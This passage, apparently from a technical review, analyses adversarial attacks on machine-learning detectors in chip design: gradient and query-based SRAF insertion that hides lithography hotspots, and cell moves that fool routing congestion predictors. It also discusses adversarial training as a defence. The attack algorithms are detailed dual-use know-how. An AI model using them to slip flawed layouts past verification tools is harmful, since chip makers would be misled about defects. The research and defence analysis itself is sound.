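An empty clip would offer about 9,400 combinations of position and length for an SRAF. The 180 candidates checked for each SRAF were about 11% of the legal choices on average, so the design rules and existing shapes must have left about 1,600. Each added SRAF requires 181 forward runs of the network, one to calculate the gradient and 180 to check candidates, so a clip that uses the full allowance of 20 SRAFs requires 3,620. All of these runs take place on the attacker's own copy of the network, so they use computing time but do not alert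 anyone.

### Why the attack checks its candidates

An attack on a photograph might change a pixel by 0.03, but inserting an SRAF changes between 1,600 and 3,600 pixels from 0 to 1. The gradient gives only the loss's rate of change at the start of that change. In an invented example of what can go wrong, the detector gives a clip a hotspot probability of 0.80, so the loss is $2 \times 0.80^2 = 1.28$, and an SRAF can legally go in three places.

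| Candidate (invented) | Gradient sum | Loss estimated from the gradient | Actual loss after insertion | Actual hotspot probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.60 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| B | −0.40 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| C | −0.25 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

C is by far the best choice, although it ranks worst by gradient. A ranks best by gradient but has almost no effect, and B makes the detector more confident that the clip is a hotspot.

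This can happen when the loss changes unevenly as each rectangle is gradually filled. With A, the loss falls steeply at first but stops falling once the rectangle is a tenth full. With B, it falls briefly and then rises. With C, it falls slowly until the rectangle is half full, then quickly. Neural networks readily produce such curves because many of their units output zero until their input passes a certain level. A unit that was contributing to the "hotspot" answer can drop to zero, after which its contribution can't fall any further, as with A. Another unit may output zero, and so add nothing to the gradient, until the rectangle is half full, as with C.

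If $n = 1$, the attack inserts A, and the hotspot probability falls only to 0.78. If $n = 2$, it also tries B, finds that B is worse and still inserts A. It discovers C only if $n$ is at least 3. A small check parameter therefore reduces the number of network runs, but the attack may add more SRAFs than it needs or reach its limit before it fools the detector. Liu and colleagues report results only for $n = 180$, so their experiments don't show how quickly the attack weakens as $n$ falls.

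A standard bound makes the problem more precise. Suppose an attack changes $s$ pixels by an amount $\epsilon$ each, and let $\lambda$ be the fastest rate at which the gradient itself can change. The error of the straight-line estimate is then at most

$$\tfrac12\,\lambda\,\epsilon^2 s$$

The estimated effect grows in proportion to the step size $\epsilon$, but the error bound grows in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. Increasing the step size from 0.03 to 1 makes the estimate about 33 times as large and the error bound about 1,100 times as large.

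*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to study attacks that change only a few pixels of a photograph but may give them any value. These attacks resemble SRAF insertion more closely than faint noise does, since every change is large. The study compared the predicted and actual effects of changing single pixels partway through an attack. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine classifiers of small photographs. On five classifiers of larger photographs, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04, so the size of the predicted effect was almost useless as a guide to the actual effect. On two of these five, changes to the 0.1% of pixels with the best predicted effects moved the output slightly in the wrong direction on average.

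The study concludes that an attack should use the gradient to propose changes and the real loss to decide whether to accept them. When the researchers let their own attack accept every proposed change, the share of images on which it failed rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues' check parameter follows much the same logic, but their algorithm always inserts the best of the $n$ candidates, even if all of them increase the loss. In the example, it would have inserted B if B had been the only candidate. The algorithm also cannot remove a mistaken SRAF. It takes the top $n$ candidates in order, whereas *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* draws candidates at random, favoring high-ranked ones, so misleading rankings at the top of the list do less harm. Changing these three behaviors might improve the attack on layouts, but the photograph results may not carry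 over, because an SRAF covers thousands of pixels and some of the errors could cancel out in the sum.

### The group gradient method

In 2021, Yang and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, proposed the group gradient method to address two problems they saw in the pixel-gradient attack. First, an SRAF's rectangle has to be filled completely, so some of its pixels may push the detector the wrong way. Second, the attack only inserts SRAFs, although removing an existing one might fool the detector just as well. The group gradient method gives each possible insertion or removal a single weight and optimises all the weights together.

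The attack begins by listing candidate changes. Every sub-resolution assist feature (SRAF) already in the clip is a candidate for removal. For insertions, a program scans the clip at regular intervals and proposes a rectangle at each point, 40 nm wide and of random length up to 90 nm. It keeps a rectangle only if it breaks no design rule with the existing shapes or the rectangles already listed. A clip has about 100 candidates, and any combination of them is legal.

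Write $X$ for the image of the clip and $X_i$ for an image of candidate $i$ alone, with the value 1 where an inserted SRAF would go, −1 where an SRAF would disappear and 0 elsewhere. Let $f$ be an output of the detector that is positive for "hotspot" and negative for "non-hotspot". The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i X_i\Big\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\Big(X + \sum_i \alpha_i X_i\Big) < 0, \qquad \alpha_i \in \{0,1\}$$

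The weight $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the attacker makes change $i$ and 0 otherwise. The first expression is the number of altered pixels, so the problem is to fool the detector while altering as few pixels as possible.

With 100 candidates there are $2^{100}$ combinations, far too many to try, and gradients can't be used on weights that jump between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues therefore let each weight take any value in between, as if an SRAF could be 30% present. They write the weight as a sigmoid function of an unrestricted number $\beta_i$:

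$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_i}}$$

$\alpha_i$ stays between 0 and 1 for any value of $\beta_i$. To save computing time, they also replace the pixel count with the simpler sum $\|\alpha\|_2^2 = \sum_i \alpha_i^2$, and they prove a bound on the resulting error. The error is small for insertions. Because the rectangles do not overlap, the original expression is the same sum with each term multiplied by the rectangle's area, and the largest area is only 2.25 times the smallest.

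The condition that the detector must be fooled is harder to handle. Yang and colleagues move it into the quantity to be minimised, using a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha,\lambda) = \|\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda\, f\Big(X+\sum_i \alpha_i X_i\Big)$$

The first term favours few changes and the second favours a "non-hotspot" answer. After each run of the network, the program updates the variables:

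$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i - \Big(2\alpha_i + \lambda\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i}\Big)\,\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda - f$$

The factor $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ is the slope of the sigmoid. The derivative $\partial f/\partial\alpha_i$ is the pixel gradient summed over candidate $i$, with the sign reversed for a removal.

At the start, when all the weights are close to 0, this sum contains essentially the same information as the sums in the pixel-gradient attack, including the contributions of any pixels that work against the attack. Unlike that attack, the group method then increases the promising candidates' weights, recalculates the gradient with all of them partly present, and adjusts the weights again. A candidate like A in the invented example, whose benefit disappears early, can therefore lose its advantage as the weights grow. The method can also account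 for SRAFs that work well only in combination.

### An unusual multiplier

The update of $\lambda$ runs in the opposite direction to the usual one. In a standard Lagrangian method, the multiplier is a penalty for breaking a condition, and it rises for as long as the condition is broken:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \rho f)$$

where $\rho$ is a positive step size. At the start of an attack $f$ is positive, because the detector still recognises the hotspot, so the standard update would increase the pressure to fool it. The update used by Yang and colleagues reduces that pressure.

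They acknowledge that $\lambda$ falls in the early steps and that the attack can fail if $\lambda$ becomes too small, because the gradient of $f$ then hardly affects the weights. They therefore start with a large value, $\lambda = 10^5$, which they say makes the procedure more like ordinary minimisation with a penalty on large weights than a true method of Lagrange multipliers.

The attack performs at most six updates. If $f$ is around 1, these updates lower $\lambda$ from 100,000 to about 99,994, so the multiplier is effectively constant and the direction of its update hardly matters.

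The large constant, $\lambda = 100{,}000$, also compensates for the starting weights. Every $\beta_i$ begins at −10, which makes $\alpha_i$ about 0.000045 and leaves the clip almost unchanged. The slope of the sigmoid is equally small there, so without a large $\lambda$ the weights would barely move in six updates. Multiplying 0.000045 by 100,000 gives about 4.5, so a useful gradient can move $\beta_i$ noticeably. Starting at −20 would reduce that product to about 0.0002. Starting at 0 would make every candidate half present, and the clip would no longer resemble the original. The slides by Yang and colleagues compare these three starting points and smaller values of $\lambda$ as evidence that the settings matter.

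With $\lambda$ this large, the penalty on the weights has very little effect unless the gradient is extremely small. The alterations stay small mainly because the final selection directly limits the number of changes.

### From partial SRAFs to a real layout

A clip with SRAFs that are 30% present cannot be manufactured, so when the partly altered clip gives a negative $f$, the program returns to the original clip and makes whole changes one at a time, starting with the candidate with the largest weight. It runs the detector after each change and stops once the clip is classified as "non-hotspot". If it reaches the limit on changes first, it goes back to updating the weights, up to a total of six updates.

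This final selection is greedy, in that it follows one order and never reconsiders an earlier choice. It does at least test real layouts, so it cannot mistake a success with partial SRAFs for a success with whole ones. One clip in the presentation began with $f = 0.6005$. The first change lowered it to 0.4984, the second to 0.0835 and the third to −1.043, which fooled the detector. If the program made these changes in the order of their weights, as the algorithm specifies, the lowest-weighted of the three had the greatest effect. The third change may have been strong only because the other two were already in place. (The paper suggests that $f$ could be the difference between the two class probabilities, but that difference can never be below −1. The slides describe $f$ as a logit, the unbounded number from which a network calculates a probability.)

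The group method needs few runs of the network. With three changes allowed, six rounds require at most six gradient calculations and 18 checks of whole changes, whereas the pixel-gradient attack with $n = 180$ needs 181 runs for every SRAF. However, the group method considers only about 100 randomly generated candidates, so it can miss a good position if the candidate generated there has the wrong length.

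### Results on 1,600 hotspots

Yang and colleagues trained a CNN on 34,356 clips, of which 2,454 were hotspots, and attacked it with both methods. They tested four groups of 400 hotspot clips, with a limit of one, two or three SRAF changes per clip, and measured the share of hotspots that the detector still found. The last two columns below give the drop in that share as an attack success rate.

| SRAF changes allowed | Hotspots found after group gradient attack | Hotspots found after pixel-gradient attack | Success rate, group | Success rate, pixel |
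|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.94% | 83.94% | – | – |
| 1 | 61.81% | 73.44% | 26.4% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 51.31% | 64.13% | 38.9% | 23.6% |
| 3 | 45.75% | 56.06% | 45.5% | 33.2% |

The group method outperformed the pixel method in all four groups at every limit. With one change, it reduced detection more than the pixel method did with two, and with two changes, more than the pixel method did with three. The paper's counts of adversarial clips are slightly lower than the table implies. For the group method with one change, the average count is 83.5 per group of 400, but the drop in detection corresponds to 88.5. The paper does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the comparison.

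The reason the group method outperformed the pixel method is less clear. Unlike the pixel method, it optimises the weights jointly and can remove SRAFs. Yang and colleagues report no test that restricted the group method to inserting SRAFs, so either feature could account for most of its advantage. They also do not state the check parameter they used for the pixel method. Their formula for the pixel method selects SRAFs by gradient sum alone, but a diagram in the slides includes the step that compares actual losses. Without that step, the pixel method would have been an unfairly weak baseline.

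Liu and colleagues' experiments offer a rough check on this. About 13% of the successful attacks on Network A and 10% of those on Network B needed only one SRAF. Yang and colleagues had a similar success rate with one SRAF, 12.5%, so their version of the pixel method was probably not badly weakened, though the detectors and clips were different. The small limits on added SRAFs also explain why these success rates are much lower than the 99.7% that Liu and colleagues reached on Network A, where the attack could add up to 20.

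With one change allowed, the pixel method averaged 7.83 seconds per clip and the group method 11.35 seconds. Yang and colleagues give the times for two and three changes only in a chart. The pixel method takes considerably longer with each extra change because it has to repeat its search. The group method spends most of its time updating the weights, which it does at most six times regardless of how many changes are allowed.

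These times depend heavily on the software. On the same model of graphics card, Liu and colleagues' own program averaged 8.6 seconds and 5.3 inserted SRAFs per clip on Network A, or about 1.6 seconds per SRAF. Either attack is fast enough for a supplier to disguise a few thousand flawed clips. Even at 11.35 seconds each, 5,000 clips would take about 16 hours on one card.

In their 2022 study of defences, *Robustify ML-Based Lithography Hotspot Detectors*, Pan, Chang and colleagues used the group method as their attack because of its higher reported success rate. Their definition of success, like that of Yang and colleagues, depends only on the detector's output.

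Yang and colleagues verified their original clips by simulation but report no simulation of the altered ones. Their problem statement requires an altered clip to remain a hotspot, so their success rates may include clips that no longer qualify. When Liu and colleagues simulated clips altered by the pixel-gradient attack, 84.4% of those that fooled Network A were still hotspots, as were 77.4% of those that fooled Network B. If similar shares held for Yang and colleagues' clips, real missed hotspots would account for 17 to 19 points of the 22-percentage-point fall from a single change.

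The true share could be higher or lower. An attack that makes one to three changes has fewer chances to repair a clip by accident than Liu and colleagues' attack, which typically added five to eight SRAFs. Removing an SRAF that the mask software had inserted to improve printing also seems more likely to preserve a defect than to fix it. But an unknown number of the 1,600 clips may have been so close to the 2 nm limit that a single change removed the defect.

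## Gradient attacks on routing congestion predictors

An SRAF added to fool a hotspot detector can also repair the hotspot, so researchers have to simulate every altered clip to know whether the attack worked. Attacks on routing congestion predictors can avoid this problem by allowing only changes that should not alter the correct answer.

### Congestion on the routing grid

Routing software works in two stages. Global routing divides the chip into a grid of rectangles called G-cells and decides which of them the wire for each net will cross. (A net is a set of pins that must be connected to one another.) Detailed routing then draws the exact metal lines. Each G-cell has room for only so many wires, and Sheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HGRP*, define its congestion as the share by which demand exceeds capacity:

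$$\text{congestion}_{i,j} = \frac{\max(\text{demand}_{i,j} - \text{capacity}_{i,j},\ 0)}{\text{capacity}_{i,j}}$$

A G-cell with room for 20 wires and a demand for 25 has a congestion of 0.25. Congestion forces wires to detour, which slows signals, and can cause design-rule violations in detailed routing.

*VeriHGN* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that routing can take up to 70% of total design time and that designers often have to repeat it. A congestion predictor estimates the whole congestion map from the placement, before any routing. This is strictly a regression, because it outputs a number for each G-cell, but a threshold turns it into a classifier. Sheng and colleagues flag a G-cell as a congestion hotspot if its value is above the 90th percentile of the training data.

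Many predictors use a quick estimate called RUDY (rectangular uniform wire density), which spreads each net's wire evenly over the smallest rectangle containing its pins. If the rectangle has width $w$ and height $h$, the net adds $1/w + 1/h$ to every point inside, and the RUDY map is the sum over all nets.

### Moves that leave global routing unchanged

Holtz, Wang and colleagues attack such predictors in *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors* by moving cells, which are the gates and other components placed on the chip. They argue that global routing depends only on which G-cell each component is in, so moving a component within its G-cell changes neither the routing nor the true congestion map. They also limit how many cells can move, usually to 1% of those in the design.

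Let $x_i$ be the original horizontal coordinate of cell $i$, and let $l_i$ and $u_i$ be the edges of its G-cell. The permitted layouts are

$$S = \{\, z : l_i \le z_i \le u_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } z_i \ne x_i \text{ for at most } k \text{ cells} \,\}$$

The same rule applies to the vertical coordinates.

If the argument holds, any large change in the prediction is an error, and nobody has to rerun the router to prove it. But the argument has gaps. A cell's pins are spread over its area, so moving a cell near the edge of a G-cell could push a pin into the next G-cell even if the cell's own coordinate stays inside. The rule also allows overlaps. In the test layouts, cells were meant to fill 70% to 90% of the placement area, so some moved cells probably landed on their neighbours. A layout with overlapping cells is not legal, and the software that removes overlaps might undo the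 attack. Holtz and colleagues don't report checking for either problem or rerunning the router.

*CLDRoute* (2026) notes that one placement can lead to several routing outcomes, depending on the router's choices about detours and layers. A single "true" congestion map is therefore a simplification even for an unaltered design.

### Projected gradient descent

The attack uses projected gradient descent, which alternates between an unconstrained gradient step and a projection onto the nearest permitted layout. The gradient passes back through the network and the RUDY calculation to the cell coordinates. Unlike an SRAF, a cell can move by a tiny amount, so the attack can use the gradient directly to change the layout.

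If $L$ is the quantity that the attacker wants to increase, the step from the current layout $x^{(t)}$ is

$$y = x^{(t)} + \eta_t\, s\big(\nabla L(x^{(t)})\big)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $s$ rescales the gradient. The projection first clips each coordinate to its G-cell:

$$z_i^* = \max\{l_i, \min\{y_i, u_i\}\}$$

It then calculates a gain for each cell, which measures how much closer the layout gets to $y$ if the cell moves to $z_i^*$ instead of staying at its original position:

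$$\phi_i = (y_i - x_i)^2 - (y_i - z_i^*)^2$$

The $k$ cells with the largest gains move, and the others return to their original positions.

The projection finds the permitted layout nearest to $y$, which need not be the most damaging one. Suppose that only one of two cells may move, and that G-cell positions run from 0 to 10 for both. Cell A starts at 2 and the gradient step takes it to 6, so moving it reduces the squared distance to $y$ by $4^2 - 0 = 16$. Cell B starts at 9 and the step takes it to 19, but clipping stops it at 10, so moving it reduces the squared distance by $10^2 - 9^2 = 19$. The projection therefore moves B, although B can travel only 1 unit. If the steps are proportional to the gradient, a linear estimate shows that moving A has the larger effect on $L$, in the ratio $4 \times 4 = 16$ to $10 \times 1 = 10$. A different selection rule might make the attack stronger.

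Holtz and colleagues also add momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. If $u^{(t+1)}$ is the projected layout, the next one is

$$x^{(t+1)} = P_S\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\big(u^{(t+1)} - x^{(t)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\big(x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)}\big)\Big)$$

where $P_S$ is the projection and $\alpha = 0.75$. The step size starts at twice the width of a G-cell and falls steadily to a tenth of the width. Each attack runs for 100 iterations from each of five random starting points and keeps the best result, so it needs about 500 gradient calculations per layout.

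### With or without the true map

Holtz and colleagues tested two versions of the attack, and both need the network's weights. One version needs no knowledge of the true congestion. It tries to reduce the predicted congestion everywhere, as measured by the average squared value of the predicted map:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{WH}\,\|f_\theta(M)\|_F^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of input maps, $f_\theta(M)$ is the prediction and $W \times H$ is the size of the grid. This version suits an attacker who wants a congested design to look clean.

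The other version increases the error between the prediction and the true map, so it can create false hotspots as well as hide real ones. The attacker has to run a global router on the original design to get the true map. One run is enough if the permitted moves leave the routing unchanged.

Placement tools already use almost the same gradient to reduce real congestion. *RoutePlacer* (Hou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) adds up a GNN's predicted congestion and moves cells in the direction that reduces it, which lowered total routing overflow by up to 16%. The cells can move across the chip, so the real congestion can fall along with the prediction. The attack keeps cells within their G-cells, so only the prediction should fall.

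A placement tool could also unintentionally produce layouts that fool its own predictor. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) used projected gradient descent to adjust placements until a network predicted that signals would miss their timing deadlines by less. On one circuit, the real timing improved for about 20 steps but got worse after step 22, when the placement no longer resembled the training data. This result concerns timing, but a congestion predictor could fail in the same way.

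That accident seems a more likely problem than a dishonest supplier. Anyone who wants to manufacture an unrouted design must first route it, and will then discover the congestion. A successful attack would therefore waste time but could hardly put a defect in the finished chip.

### Results on CircuitNet

Holtz and colleagues used CircuitNet, an open dataset of more than 10,000 layouts generated from six processor designs with 20,350 to 61,677 cells each. Moving 1% of a layout's cells therefore moves roughly 200 to 620 cells. They trained on 70% of the data and attacked every layout in the other 30%.

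One target was a fully convolutional network (a CNN that outputs an image) that Siting Liu and others designed in 2021. Siting Liu is not the Liu who led the hotspot study. The network takes a RUDY map, a pin-based variant of it, and a map of the large blocks as inputs. The other target was a GNN with a single graph layer.

The main measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the predicted map with the true map region by region:

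$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2m\hat m + C_1}{m^2 + \hat m^2 + C_1} \times \frac{2c + C_2}{v + \hat v + C_2}$$

Here $m$ and $\hat m$ are the means of the true and predicted maps in the region, $v$ and $\hat v$ are their variances, $c$ is their covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. Identical maps score 1. As a control, Holtz and colleagues picked 1% of the cells at random and moved them as far as their G-cells allowed.

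| Layouts | Convolutional network | Convolutional network, adversarially trained | GNN | GNN, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.804 | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| Random moves, 1% of cells | 0.797 | 0.712 | 0.797 | 0.693 |
| Attack without true map, 1% | 0.626 | 0.683 | 0.613 | 0.764 |
| Attack without true map, 5% | 0.515 | 0.618 | 0.503 | 0.739 |
| Attack with true map, 1% | 0.453 | 0.701 | 0.446 | 0.694 |
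| Attack with true map, 5% | 0.433 | 0.719 | 0.422 | 0.695 |

The study seems to exist only as a February 2024 preprint. The publication list on Holtz's home page, *Chester Holtz*, includes no conference or journal version, and the copy in the US National Science Foundation's repository has the same results.

The attack without the true map lowered predicted congestion, as intended. With 1% of the cells moved, the convolutional network's congestion score fell by 88%, from 0.010 to 0.0012. The score is an average of squares, so the typical predicted value, measured by the square root of the score, fell by less: 65%, from 0.10 to about 0.035. Some predicted congestion therefore remained, although Holtz and colleagues call such predictions congestion-free. Moving 5% of the cells lowered the score only slightly further, to 0.0011. The GNN's score fell from 0.011 to 0.0013 with 1% of the cells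 moved and to 0.0012 with 5%.

The attack with the true map left the convolutional network's score at 0.011, close to its original value, even though SSIM fell much further. The network predicted about as much congestion as before, but in the wrong places.

SSIM probably understates the harm done by the attack that doesn't use the true congestion map. Hu and colleagues point out that most of a layout has almost no congestion, so a nearly constant prediction can have a low average error and still be useless for finding hotspots. An engineer looking for congested regions might prefer a map with misplaced hotspots to one with hardly any, because the misplaced hotspots would at least prompt a closer look.

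Holtz and colleagues don't report how many flagged G-cells the attack cleared, so their results can't be converted into an attack success rate. They report that nearly all the attacked layouts had an SSIM below 0.8, a published minimum for a good predictor. The size of the drop is much better evidence of the attack's effect than the crossing of this threshold, because the convolutional network averaged only 0.804 on unaltered layouts and random moves were enough to bring the average below 0.8. When Sheng and colleagues retrained the same type of network on four CircuitNet designs and evaluated it on the other two, its SSIM was 0.779 without any attack.

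### Why such small moves might matter

RUDY is one possible explanation, although Holtz and colleagues did not test it. Suppose a net's two pins are in the same G-cell, 0.2 G-cell widths apart in each direction. The net adds $1/0.2 + 1/0.2 = 10$ to the RUDY map within its rectangle. If one cell moves so that the pins are 0.8 apart in each direction, the contribution falls to 2.5. The global router is unaffected because the net never leaves its G-cell. An attacker could look for many such nets where the neural network is sensitive.

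The details of the RUDY calculation would then matter a lot. *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* (2026) notes that practical versions set a minimum width and height for very thin nets, sometimes the size of a grid cell. If a minimum applied to every net, both contributions in the example would be the same. In *GRADPlace*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify the lack of explicit routes as a broader weakness of learned congestion predictors. Their placement tool instead calculates congestion from movable route segments.

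### After adversarial training

Holtz and colleagues then retrained both networks on training data that included attacked layouts, which made up, for example, half of each batch. Against the attack with the true map on 1% of cells, SSIM rose from 0.453 to 0.701 for the convolutional network and from 0.446 to 0.694 for the GNN. The attack without the true map no longer produced nearly blank maps, and the GNN's score fell only from 0.011 to 0.0098. The convolutional network's SSIM under that attack improved much less, from 0.626 to 0.683.

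Random moves reduced the convolutional network's SSIM by 0.007 before retraining and by 0.085 afterwards, so by this measure the defence made it more sensitive to ordinary variation. Yet the retrained network's printed congestion scores and average errors on the unaltered and randomly altered layouts are identical to the original network's, so the table seems likely to contain a copying error.

The attack may also have searched poorly on the retrained convolutional network. The version meant to lower the congestion score raised it from 0.010 for the unchanged layout to 0.011 with 1% of the cells moved and 0.012 with 5%, unless those rows describe differently trained networks. Misleading gradients could cause this, and a search that used only the network's output would be a good test.

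### Random moves as a control

The random moves show that the original networks tolerate most small shifts. Randomly moving 1% of the cells lowered the convolutional network's SSIM by 0.007, while the attacks lowered it by 0.179 without the true map and 0.351 with it. The attacks did 24 and 47 times as much damage under the same limits because they used the gradient to choose the moves. Random moves also slightly raised the congestion score instead of lowering it.

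But the control moved cells without using the network, whereas the attack could adjust its moves hundreds of times. A black-box attacker could also adjust, by submitting layouts and keeping the moves that lowered the predicted congestion. Each query would return a whole congestion map, from which the attacker could calculate the score that the gradient attack reduces. Estimating a full gradient by shifting one coordinate at a time would take nearly 90,000 queries for a design with 44,836 cells, but a search could move many cells at once and need far fewer. Holtz and colleagues ran no query attack, so their study can't show whether white-box attacks are more effective than black-box ones.

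## Searching by confidence score, and how it compares with gradients

Liu and colleagues attacked the same two hotspot detectors with gradients and with queries, so their study allows the comparison that the congestion study does not. Their black-box attacker reads the hotspot probability of each submitted clip and tries every option:

1. List every legal way to add one SRAF to the flawed clip, using six lengths and a 40 nm grid of positions.
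2. Insert each candidate by itself into a copy of the clip, calculate the copy's DCT coefficients, submit them and record the hotspot probability.
3. Keep the SRAF that gave the lowest probability.
4. Stop if the detector now classifies the clip as a non-hotspot. Otherwise return to step 1 with the altered clip, up to a limit of 20 SRAFs.

If $x$ is the current clip, $C(x)$ the set of SRAFs that fit legally into it and $X_k$ an image of candidate $k$ alone, each round inserts

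$$k^* = \arg\min_{k \in C(x)} P(x + X_k)$$

where $P$ is the hotspot probability. Liu and colleagues minimise $2P^2$, which gives the same choice. The search would work with any score that rises and falls with the probability.

Each SRAF has roughly 1,600 legal candidates, so the exhaustive search needs about 32,000 queries for a clip that uses all 20 allowed SRAFs.

Attacks on photographs often need far fewer queries, although a photograph offers many more possible changes. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes two common approaches, gradient estimation and random search, both of which date from before 2020. Both approaches need major changes to work on a chip layout.

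### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker without the weights can estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and seeing how the score responds. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raise one pixel value $x_i$ by a tiny amount $h$, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two losses:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ is the attacker's loss, $e_i$ is an image with the value 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $h = 0.0001$. Estimating the gradient takes two queries per pixel value. An input image for Inception-v3, a widely used image network, has 268,203 values, so one full gradient would take 536,406 queries.

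Chen and colleagues' program updates 128 values at a time instead of calculating full gradients. It starts with a coarse 32 × 32 pattern of noise, enlarged to cover the photograph, and later concentrates on the regions that have changed most. The attack was about as successful as a leading white-box attack but took longer.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), adds a random noise pattern $u_i$ to the image, then subtracts it, and averages the results over $n$ patterns:

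$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i) - P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise and $P$ is now the probability of the class that the attacker wants. An estimate takes $2n$ queries however many pixels the image has. The attack made Inception-v3 assign a randomly chosen wrong class to 99.2% of photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries. Ilyas and colleagues estimate that this is 100 to 1,000 times fewer than earlier gradient estimation needed.

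Later methods make more progress per step. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) reports an attack 5.92 times as fast, measured in steps, as one using a basic gradient estimator. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) reports a fourfold speedup on the same kind of task with a method that reuses the results of earlier queries.

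The tiny changes these methods rely on disappear on a layout. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, explain that a classifier of black-and-white images accepts only 0s and 1s, so rounding erases any small change. The smallest change that survives rounding flips a pixel completely. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, met a milder form of this problem with a text-reading system that rounds brightness to 256 levels and compresses the image. They made their test changes large enough to survive both steps.

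The design rules forbid even that on a layout, where the smallest legal change is a whole SRAF. The corresponding difference in scores is

$$P(x) - P(x + X_k)$$

Balkanski and colleagues call the equivalent quantity for a single pixel a discrete derivative. The exhaustive attack measures the quantity for every legal SRAF, so it is a form of finite-difference estimation that uses whole edits instead of tiny changes to pixels.

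Liu and colleagues' attacker could also estimate an ordinary gradient, because the attacker submits DCT coefficients, which can take fractional values. Network A, the smaller of the two detectors, takes 12,800 coefficients as input, so a full estimate would take 25,600 queries. The attacker could then use the DCT formula to rank SRAFs as the white-box attack does. But this would take 16 times as many queries as trying each SRAF directly, and would give only a linear estimate of each SRAF's effect.

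Random directions would reduce the number of queries but give a rougher estimate. With $q$ random directions and $d$ coefficients, the estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient is typically about

$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{q+d}}$$

With 800 directions, which also take 1,600 queries, this is about 0.24. Such errors matter more in an attack on a layout, where the attacker has to choose individual SRAFs from the ranking, than in an attack on a photograph, where they partly cancel over many small steps. If the tool accepted only layout files, the attacker could not submit fractional coefficients.

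### Searching at random

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It first covers a photograph with faint vertical stripes. It then picks a square at random, shifts its colours by the largest permitted amount and submits the result to the classifier. It keeps the change if the loss falls and discards it otherwise. Each attempt takes one query, and the squares shrink as the search continues.

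Against ResNet-50, another common image network, the attack succeeded on all correctly classified photographs in a sample of 1,000. It needed an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changes over random pixels instead of grouping them in squares, the average rose to 339. They explain that a convolutional network processes an image through small filters, and a solid square completely fills more of them.

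*Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces the squares with regions that follow the contents of the picture. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need only dozens of queries. It names BruSLe (2024) as a leading attack when the attacker may change only a few pixels. BruSLe uses the results of earlier queries to learn which pixels to change.

Square Attack's stripes and squares would break the design rules of a chip layout, but an attacker could use the same procedure with SRAFs, inserting one at random and keeping it if the hotspot probability falls. Square Attack can alter every pixel in a photograph, whereas Liu and colleagues allow only 20 SRAFs, and a random search could use all 20 on insertions that barely lower the probability.

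Balkanski and colleagues tested SimBA, an attack that flips random pixels and keeps each flip that lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer, on black-and-white images of characters. It quickly fooled one network on about 40% of the images and another on 65%, but then reached the limit on changed pixels and made no further progress. A search that always chose the best pixel fooled both networks on close to 100% of the images.

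A compromise would be to test a random sample of SRAFs in each round and keep the best. With a sample of 50, the chance of including at least one of the most effective 5% is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

This would take about a thirtieth as many queries as the exhaustive search. But the top 5% of 1,600 candidates includes 80 SRAFs, and the weakest of those may be much less useful than the best. Liu and colleagues did not test this compromise, so its effect on the success rate is unknown.

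### Searching legal edits with fewer queries

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) describes what is probably the general method closest to SRAF insertion. It raises or lowers the pixel values in each part of a photograph by the full permitted amount, so the attacker has a finite set of choices and needs no gradient. The search starts with large blocks and moves to smaller ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it takes an average of 722 queries on Inception-v3.

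An attacker could search a layout in the same way, trying widely spaced positions first and then the positions around the best ones. This should work reasonably well on these detectors because they use only low frequencies, so neighbouring positions within a block tend to have similar effects. The six SRAF lengths at each position also overlap heavily, so the attacker could start with one length per position and then test the other lengths at the most promising positions. The first pass would take about 270 queries instead of 1,600.

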